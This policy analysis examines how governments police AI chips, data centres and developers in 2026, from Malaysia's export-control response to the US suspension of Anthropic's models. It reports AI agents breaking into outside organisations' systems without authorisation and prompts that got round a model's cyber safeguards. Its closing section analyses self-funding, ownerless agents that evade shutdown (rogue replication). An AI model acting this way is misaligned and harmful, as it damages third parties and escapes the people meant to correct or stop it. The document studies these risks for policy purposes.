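After the rule, Nvidia halted shipments and the financing deals stalled. The United States blacklisted a group of Megaspeed entities on 24 November, and The Straits Times names three that were listed under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. Malaysia replied that only two of them were Malaysian. "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, so PT Megaspeed International is presumably the subsidiary that Indonesian police had searched, though it may have used a Malaysian address.

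Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly lost a US$150 million computing deal in Indonesia and has been looking for capacity in Europe. A European data centre wouldn't need the licence that Indonesia now requires for every advanced chip. But the customer test applies in Europe too, so Moonshot would gain little by moving unless it rented less than the threshold or its new host had chips that the United States doesn't control.

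The loss to Malaysia as a whole looks modest. The Malaysian bank CIMB expects economic growth in 2027 to be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case with six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Business Times reports that analysts expect business to shift towards American cloud companies, which are the main clients of several Malaysian builders. One research team thinks Malaysia may gain projects from American companies that face restrictions on building at home.

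This helps explain Malaysia's choice. In the first nine months of 2026, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of its approved investment and Chinese investors for about 38 billion. Defying Washington would have put the American investment at risk, and data centres that depend on Nvidia could not have served their Chinese customers for long anyway.

### Malaysia's answers in November

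Malaysia's current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, and his colleagues changed their position within about two weeks. The statements below come from *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), CNA, The Straits Times and The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Trade minister | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, since there is no credible evidence or foreign request |
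| 12 November | Trade minister | No plan to investigate, and no law to use if Speedmatrix bought the chips for its own use in data centres; a disclosure law is on the way |
| 13 November | Trade ministry | It has cleared nobody, and is checking with customs whether chips have left the country |
| 18 November | Trade minister | Data centres should comply with the American rule; Malaysia has received no evidence of illegal re-exports |
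| 24 November | Trade minister | Agencies are still verifying the facts about Speedmatrix; questions about the police investigation go to the home minister |
| 25 November | Second finance minister | "We will comply" |

By 18 November CNA was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix.

The minister's answer on 12 November was probably correct under Malaysian law. Six days later he wanted data centres to comply with an American rule that Malaysia had not adopted. The law had not changed in between, and his ministry still had little information, so the change was mostly in willingness to act.

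His demand for evidence is harder to judge. On 18 November he said, "We cannot simply accuse," and asked for the shipping manifests of any company suspected of re-exporting chips. That is a fair standard for a criminal case, but customs officers had always been able to check Malaysia's own records, and his ministry announced such a check only after the scandal broke. The Prime Minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States.

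On 24 November the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Straits Times, considers this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose them. He recommends a confidential channel for operators to report without exposing trade secrets.

Under the planned disclosure rules, the government would learn who operates each data centre and where it is, as well as its power use and GPU imports. The ministry also says it will continually collect customer information. But the duty to declare GPUs will cover only those subject to American export controls. A data centre with chips from elsewhere would not have to declare them, even if it ran a service dangerous to Malaysians.

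Malaysia's data-centre bill, which may contain these duties, is not due in Parliament until 2027, but American licence applications are due by mid-February. So for a while, BIS and Nvidia could easily know more than the Malaysian government about who uses Malaysian data centres.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and China

Singapore acted much earlier, in February 2025. Its police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud over sales of Dell and Supermicro servers that may have reached China through Malaysia. Singapore therefore didn't need to enforce American export law, or pass a law about AI chips, to prosecute people who may have lied about where the servers would go. Malaysia could do the same only if somebody had made false statements there, for example on a customs form.

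Singapore also opened an inquiry in 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed. In November 2026 its authorities said that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans. Indonesian police, by contrast, searched a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked them to. American officials have reasons to be careful with evidence during their own investigation, but some of the host states' apparent reluctance may have been a lack of information that the United States could have supplied.

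Singapore's work did not keep it off the list of five countries. BIS treats it as a place with a high risk of diversion, and it may well be one, since a strict port with a lot of trade can still see more smuggling than a lax port with very little. But its government got no visible reward for acting first. Thailand got the same licence requirement, although it had done less, as far as is publicly known, and its approval process for data centres focuses on power and the environment.

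China can also put pressure on hosts. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. Tan expects controls on cloud computing would also invite retaliation, and notes that China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets.

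If China threatened Malaysia in the same way, that would give Malaysia a reason not to enforce the rules and could cancel out the American threat. So far Malaysia has had less to fear from China than from the United States, because its data centres can't replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones at short notice.

### What outside pressure changed

The scandal, the rule and the blacklisting came within about three weeks, so it is difficult to say which American act prompted Malaysia's response, but the order of events gives some guidance. Malaysia announced its customs check and disclosure law before the rule appeared, though The Straits Times was already describing the country as expecting new controls. The minister told operators to comply after BIS had released the rule, and the ministry's notice telling them not to serve Megaspeed came after the blacklisting. Each step went a little further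 than the last and followed new pressure or the expectation of it.

The scope of Malaysia's rules is stronger evidence that the government wants to keep its supply of American chips. The permits of July 2025 cover AI chips of American origin, and the disclosure duty will cover chips under American control. A government worried about AI services in general would have little reason to limit its rules to these chips.

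Malaysia's promises are also easier to observe than its enforcement. It has announced an investigation, a notice to operators and a bill, but has prosecuted nobody in the Megaspeed case. The ministry's notice may still have an effect without a prosecution, because a landlord that ignored it would also have to justify doing so to its bank and to Nvidia.

The pressure depends on the United States government keeping the rule and enforcing it. BIS says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about issuing it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and courts might reject parts of the rule if BIS lacked the authority to issue them. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggles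 to enforce its hardware controls. If operators concluded that BIS would back down or fail to check, some would probably wait out the 90 days without applying.

### Chips the United States does not control

BIS can control chips made outside the United States if they depend on American technology, and National Law Review reports that it has kept this power worldwide for advanced computing chips. In practice, the main exception is chips designed and made in China, which the United States may object to but can't withhold.

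Suppose a data centre in Johor used only Chinese chips and rented them to a company that ran a dangerous service. Nvidia would have no shipment to halt, the operator would need no licence from BIS, and Malaysia's disclosure rules wouldn't cover the chips. Lenders might not worry either, unless they expected the United States to blacklist the operator for other reasons. The foreign penalty term in the earlier inequality for a host's choice would be close to zero, so Malaysia would mainly weigh the harm to its own residents against the investment it might lose. It would not act in the example where a tenth of the harm fell at home.

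China would be the supplier state in this case, and could refuse to sell more chips. It might do so if the service harmed Chinese users or defied Chinese censorship, but it has no obvious reason to protect patients in France.

For now such a data centre would be hard to build on a large scale, because Chinese companies have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, according to Tan. He also warns that expensive customer checks could push data centres in the region towards Chinese hardware once there is enough of it. A site with both Nvidia and Chinese chips would be easier for the United States to influence, since it could threaten the supply of Nvidia chips to one hall because of activity in another. That threat would weaken as the operator bought more of its chips from China.

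## The United States as host of the largest AI developers

The American government presses other host states to police data centres that bring those states billions of dollars, but it has even more to lose from acting against its own AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States and run much of their hardware there, which makes it both their home state and their main host state. The country also has strong courts, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. If the government does not act against these companies, lack of capacity is a less likely explanation than it would be in Malaysia.

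Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $47 billion in June 2026 and its valuation was $965 billion, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026). Reuters later reported annualised revenue above $65 billion for the end of July. Press reports citing unnamed sources put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September.

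President Trump has repeatedly said that he doesn't want to slow the AI industry down. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new models because he feared for America's lead over China. The version he issued on 2 June lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June, his Commerce Secretary told one of the largest developers that it needed a licence.

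### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

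On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The order therefore did not restrict supply to Americans within the country, but it did cover an engineer in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco.

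Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer that sued over it. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government's letter expressly covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it had to disable the models "for all our customers". Its other models stayed available throughout. Some reports, including one by Dagens, wrongly say that Anthropic blocked only users outside the United States.

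The government acted here as Anthropic's home state, through its power over the company, so it didn't matter where the hardware stood.

### Does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second provision concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

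The larger doubt is whether access to a model counts as an export. When a user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, the model's weights stay on the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. Operators abroad relied on similar advice when they rented chips to Chinese companies.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the department could defend itself. Under the regulations, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if somebody has "released" the technology. BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department might reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers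 (distillation).

Under the regulations, however, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. If the possibility of slow and difficult reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

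No court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once the models were available again. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members had asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 Act required. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

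### Why the order came and how it ended

The letter gave no specific reason, and the government's motives are still not entirely clear. Anthropic understood that the Amazon findings had prompted the letter. If so, the evidence for such a drastic step looks weak. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on older models, and all of them could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

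The government may have known more than it said. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of failed talks.

Hostility towards Anthropic could also have played a part. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court. But officials also put pressure on its largest rival, OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. This suggests a wider concern about powerful models, though officials went further with Anthropic and threatened it with prosecution.

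On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on future releases.

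Spencer Fane stresses that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement but did not say what would justify it. The threat of a licence requirement therefore remained after the order ended. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary scheme.

### The response to the agent incidents

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents did more than demonstrate a possible misuse, since outsiders' systems were actually compromised. Yet the federal response was slower and gentler than it had been in June:

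| Response | Date in 2026 | What it obliges the company to do | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | 12 June | Obtain a licence before any foreign access | Yes, within hours |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | September | Answer if the committee issues a subpoena | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing that a court would enforce | No |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Hand over documents | Not without further legal action |

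The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the agency also plans to question executives under oath.

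This investigation could lead to binding orders, but probably not soon. The FTC would have to show, for example, that a company had misled customers about its safeguards. Even then, it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company disobeys it. Consumer law is also an awkward fit for a break-in at a third party's website, because the victim may never have bought anything from the developer.

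Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Such inquiries can bring out evidence and embarrass a company, but a committee cannot change a model or impose a fine for unsafe testing.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to a one-page White House accord with four layers of control, listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

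Since then the government has set some dates for the promises. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models at its first meeting. Its report on risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, or about 1 February 2027. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January. Their board committees will "aim to" meet by the same January date.

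The accord has some value because outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the company pays the auditor, and its own directors decide what to do about the findings. If the directors did nothing, the accord would give the government no new power over them.

### What Australia could demand

Other governments have fewer options when an American company's AI affects their systems. Australia was in this position after an incident involving OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

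Either house of Australia's parliament, or a committee with the necessary powers, can summon people and documents within the country, and the house can punish a refusal as contempt. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows up to six months in prison, or fines of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. Such a committee could question OpenAI's local managers and demand records that they hold in Australia.

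It could invite, but not compel, the company's chief executive to travel from San Francisco. It also could not force engineers there to hand over an agent's logs, let Australian experts inspect the model or stop a training run. An Australian manager might truthfully say that the relevant files were in California and that he could not access them.

Australian police investigating a suspected crime can also send certain data orders directly to American technology companies, under an agreement between the two countries that has been in force since January 2024. The agreement is meant for evidence about the companies' customers, and Australia may not use it to target Americans, including American corporations. To get evidence against OpenAI itself, the police would normally have to ask the US government for help.

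OpenAI has more reason to cooperate with Australia than Clearview had to cooperate with its European regulators. It sells to Australian businesses and presumably wants government contracts, so ministers could threaten not to buy from it. That gives Australia some influence over OpenAI, but the authority to halt the company's work lies with the United States.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Local officials may also have to deal with a company that the national government values. In the summer of 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted. The company brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, and ran them without an air permit.

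Counts of xAI's turbines differ because some include only those it asked to keep, while others include all those on the site. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, commissioned aerial photographs and counted 35 on the site, which is the best estimate of the peak number. Its infrared images showed heat from 33, so most were probably running.

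The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, considered the extra turbines temporary. It argued that an exemption for movable "nonroad" engines meant machines staying less than 364 days in one place didn't need its permit. The law centre replied that the exemption was never meant for turbines big enough to power a town. It gave notice in June 2025, on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP, that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act.

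On 2 July 2025 the department granted a permit, valid until January 2027, for the 15 turbines, which have a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. Opponents appealed against the permit. The department does not appear to have punished the company for its conduct in the previous year. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the wider exemption. In a new rule on turbines, it clarified that temporary and portable turbines are not nonroad engines and may need permits before they run.

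The department knew about the turbines and could have required a permit, so neither ignorance nor incapacity explains its inaction. Whether it knowingly tolerated a breach depends on whether officials honestly believed their reading of the exemption, which they may have found easier to accept because the city wanted the data centre.

The law was clearer by the time the same company, now SpaceXAI, ran its 69 generators without permits and the Justice Department sided with it in court. If the federal government had only lacked the staff to enforce air-quality law, it could have stayed out of the case. Its intervention is better evidence of a choice not to enforce than the county's inaction in 2024 was.

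Federal law allows civil penalties of roughly $124,000 a day for each violation of the Clean Air Act, or about $45 million for a violation that lasts a year. If a court counted each of the 35 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.6 billion. Even the lower figure would be a significant fine, but xAI might have been willing to pay it to open a multibillion-dollar data centre months earlier.

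### State laws with penalties

Several states have passed AI laws that their officials can enforce in court:

| State | Law | In force from | Main duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | $10,000 per violation |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
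| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois law is the closest to an ordinary licensing rule. A company in Illinois that offered a chatbot as a therapist would be providing an unlicensed service, just as an unqualified person would. State officials could act on a single advertisement, without testing the model.

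California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but their fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue is $65 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The duty to report may matter more, since officials and the public would learn of dangers that a company might otherwise keep to itself.

California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore plausibly argue that it didn't have to report an AI agent's break-in at another firm.

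The federal government has tried to override laws like these. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. But the threat of litigation may discourage a state from enforcing its law or passing another.

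States can also use older laws against AI developers, without waiting for an AI statute. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### When does the government act?

National security is the most obvious explanation for the June order. The letter cited foreign military intelligence, and the government's chip rules aim to keep computing from China. But agents that probe American government websites are also a security problem, and they did not lead to a comparable order. The difference may be that officials worry most about a foreign rival gaining an advantage. That concern supports both denying a model to foreigners and letting American companies develop the next one quickly.

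In the inequality for a host's choice, harm at home favours acting, but it explains federal behaviour poorly. Nearly all the harm from the Memphis turbines was local, and the agents' victims included American organisations, yet the authorities moved slowly in both cases. Harm at home explains the states' behaviour better. AI services can hurt residents of Illinois and New York, and those states receive only part of the benefit from companies based largely in California. California is an exception, because it regulates developers that pay a great deal of tax there.

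The benefits a government would lose also depend on how much AI activity it stops. The June order interrupted two models at one company, and Lutnick could reverse it with a letter. A general halt to training advanced models would have affected the whole industry and the investment that depends on it. A government that values its AI companies highly may still act against one of them if the interruption is short.

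Enforcement seems to depend at least as much on whether officials have a fast legal instrument as on the danger. BIS could write to Anthropic on a Friday without a hearing or the agreement of other departments. Officials have no similar instrument for an agent that breaks into a website during a company's own tests. A licence requirement for foreign users would hardly have helped, because those agents were not serving foreign customers. Letters like the one to Anthropic are confidential, so outsiders can't be certain that BIS sent no others.

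But whether the government has a legal tool to use is partly its own choice. In June, officials stretched export law to cover something it had not covered before. The administration has also declined to seek a general power to stop unsafe models, although Anthropic itself said the government should have one under a fair and transparent statute. The best-supported account, based on only one order and a handful of incidents, combines two of these explanations. The government acts fast when it sees a foreign threat and already has a legal tool it can adapt.

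The US federal government would probably leave it to France to act against an American company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to patients there. If the patients lived in Chicago, the Illinois attorney general might sue the company.

### Unsettled law instead of tolerance

A defender of the government could say that its restraint after the agent incidents isn't tolerance, because nobody knows which law the companies broke, and there may have been none to enforce. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an agent did so against its developer's wishes, prosecutors would have to say whose intention counts. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks, but no court has adopted this view.

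Good evidence supports this reading. The FTC has demanded documents, as a regulator would if it needed the facts before choosing a legal theory. The Super Intelligence Force is assigned to study how existing liability law applies to AI companies. Five months is also a short time for a complicated investigation, and a failed prosecution could set a precedent that protects the next developer.

But legal uncertainty did not stop Lutnick in June, when he acted three days after Fable 5's release on a theory that contradicted his own department's earlier advice. If officials could accept legal risk when foreigners might use a model, they could have accepted a similar risk after US systems came under attack. The White House has also helped keep the law unsettled by ruling out licensing and opposing the states that tried to write clearer duties.

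The defence is therefore fairly convincing for the agent incidents so far and for Memphis until January 2026. It is much weaker for the 69 generators, because by then the EPA had rejected the exemption that Memphis officials had relied on.

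## AI agents that pay for their own computing

Suppose the Indian developer of the medical chatbot goes bankrupt and its managers disappear, but the chatbot keeps running. It is an agent, a program that can act online as well as answer questions, so it charges patients a small fee and uses the money to rent its server in Malaysia. There is then nobody for India to give orders to or for France to fine.

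*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends what it needs to keep running, and plans and acts online without continuing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time supervision, manages its own funds, can restart on other infrastructure (so that no single party can easily shut it down), and adapts when conditions change. An AI system can have some of these properties without the others. The chatbot, for example, pays for its own computing but depends on one server, so Malaysia could stop it by cutting the server's power.

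This definition leaves out ownership. A company could launch such an agent and take a share of its earnings, and it would then be clear whom to sue. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. The hard case for a host state is an agent that is both self-funding and untethered.

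Much of the current worry goes back to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. The paper raised the concern that agents outside human control could earn money, rent computing and multiply. Its authors disagreed about how much this threat mattered.

The worry about host states has five premises:

1. Such an agent can earn enough to pay for its computing.
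2. Someone will sell it the computing.
3. The host state gains from the sale.
4. The host will not or cannot stop the agent.
5. Other states cannot compel the host to act.

### Can an agent earn enough?

In the best test so far, reported in *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had a starting balance of $600 and no assigned task except, in effect, to stay in business. None earned enough to cover its costs before the money ran out, and the researchers then put them on an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June one agent sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, equal to eight hours of that allowance. The researchers had removed a default instruction against self-preservation, so that instruction does not explain the agents' failure.

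Other evidence is weaker. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, ended up with more than $1 million of a joke currency it had promoted, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026), but few agents could repeat this speculative windfall. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) finds that the vast majority of so-called investment agents in its survey do not trade autonomously. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which the best agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard, but the figure dates from October 2025 and newer models would probably do better.

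Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, measured a market in which software pays for online services automatically. On one payment network they counted 11.64 million payments in 30 days, worth $639,049, or an average of 5.5 cents each. The average seller received about $7.60 in that time. The total includes payments by software that people or companies control, so ownerless agents must have spent less than this.

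An agent breaks even, in the formula of Qu and colleagues, when

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

The model is likely to be the largest cost:

| Income or cost | Per day |
|---|---|
| Income of the average seller in Jin and colleagues' data | $0.25 |
| Income of an agent that wrote 2,000 blog posts, according to its developer | about $29 |
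| Allowance of the OpenLife agents | $15 |
| Cost of a cheap commercial model at about $1 an hour | $24 |
| Cost of a server with eight H100 chips, assuming $2 per chip-hour | $384 |

According to its developer's figures for a single week, the blog-writing agent could pay for the cheap model but not for the server. An agent using the cheap model also depends on the company that sells access to it. Five of the six OpenLife agents used models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which could have closed their accounts. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports a developer's unverified claim to have built the first AI that funds its own existence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such projects rely on highly centralised model companies. An agent could avoid this dependence by running its own copy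 of a freely available model, but it would then have to pay for the server.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, and that costs are falling. The medical chatbot supports their point. It would cover the $384 with 384 consultations a day at $1 each, which is plausible for a service that already has patients. Masumori and colleagues observed that models that are good at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems that would pay enough to keep them running. A business that people built and then abandoned may therefore become self-funding sooner than an agent that starts from nothing.

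### Who would sell it computing?

A cloud company earns the same fee whoever the customer is, and Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, because whoever has the secret key controls the money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that buy their own servers. The researchers tested these programs on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market before any full live use. The programs distribute files, which takes far less computing than running a large AI model.

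The OpenLife agents struggled to open accounts because of phone checks and tests to confirm that a user is human, so the researchers created accounts for them and fixed failures. A bankrupt developer's accounts might stay open for a while, but a card-payment company would probably close them once it learned of the bankruptcy.

Cryptocurrency does not remove this dependence. Marino and Juels argue that governments cannot freeze or reverse transactions on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, but can act against the exchanges and wallet companies through which most people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Some currencies also have an issuer that can freeze individual balances. The payments that Jin and colleagues counted were all in one of these, USDC, a digital dollar issued by the American company Circle, and they passed through just 21 known intermediaries. Officials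 therefore have several companies to approach, although these controls have gaps.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since the administrators of its servers can still shut them down. But they list unstoppable agents among possible future dangers, and call for research into which of these dangers are realistic.

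### Would a host tolerate the agents for the money?

A server rented at $384 a day brings in about $140,000 a year. A hundred agents with a server each would spend $14 million a year, and their machines would need about 1.1 megawatts, less than 0.1 per cent of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. Evicting them would cost the country less than the full $14 million, because much of the rent pays for imported chips and another customer would probably take the servers soon.

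The inequality for a host's choice compares the harm that enforcement spares the host's residents with the revenue the host loses (R) and the cost of enforcing (C). Suppose these hundred agents do $50 million of harm a year, a tenth of it to the host's own residents, and that 80 per cent of the harm would continue from other countries after a crackdown. The crackdown would then spare the host's residents $1 million of harm a year. Suppose also that R is $1.4 million, a tenth of the rent, that C is $5 million, mostly for finding the agents among thousands of ordinary customers, and that no other state threatens a penalty.

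| Assumption | Harm spared at home | R + C | Does the host act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 million | $6.4 million | No |
| The host has no revenue to lose | $1 million | $5 million | No |
| Cloud companies identify the agents, so C is $0.2 million | $1 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Other countries also act, so only 20 per cent of the harm continues | $4 million | $6.4 million | No |
| Cloud companies identify the agents and other countries also act | $4 million | $1.6 million | Yes |

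In the first two rows, the host does nothing whether or not it earns revenue from the agents, because finding them costs more than the harm it would prevent at home. Revenue determines the outcome only in the third row, where officials already know which customers are agents. Even there, the revenue is very small for a government, and one scandal about a poisoned patient could easily outweigh it.

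So neglect and ignorance are more likely than tolerance, at least at present. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' large Chinese customers in November 2026, so it could hardly have known about an agent running on eight chips. In many countries the agent may also be breaking no law. A law against unlicensed medical advice would cover the chatbot, but almost no country has a law requiring every AI service to have an owner.

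The sums could matter more to a small hosting company or a corrupt official than to the government. A company with empty servers might depend on such customers, and $1 million is a lot of money for one official. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), cloud companies fight customer checks because they profit from rogue agents, and some countries welcome the agents as extra labour. About 100,000 rogue agents are running in the scenario by November 2026. That month has passed, and none of the works discussed here documents a confirmed agent that funds itself and has no owner.

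### Could the host, or anyone else, stop them?

An ownerless agent should be among the easiest targets for enforcement once officials have found it. It employs nobody, has no influence with ministers and cannot appeal in court, because the law does not recognise it as a party. The cloud company might object to losing a customer, but it would have little reason to spend years litigating over one server.

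Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across companies and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is probably true, but governments care a lot about prevalence. They have never eliminated online fraud, but they reduce it by closing the sites they find. The argument is stronger for an agent with copies in many countries than for one like the chatbot, but nobody has yet shown such a widely copied agent paying for itself.

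The fifth premise is legally correct, since French officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre. An ownerless agent also has no home state that could pressure its managers, but the companies that serve it do have home states. If an American cloud company owns the server, the United States can order the company to stop serving the agent.

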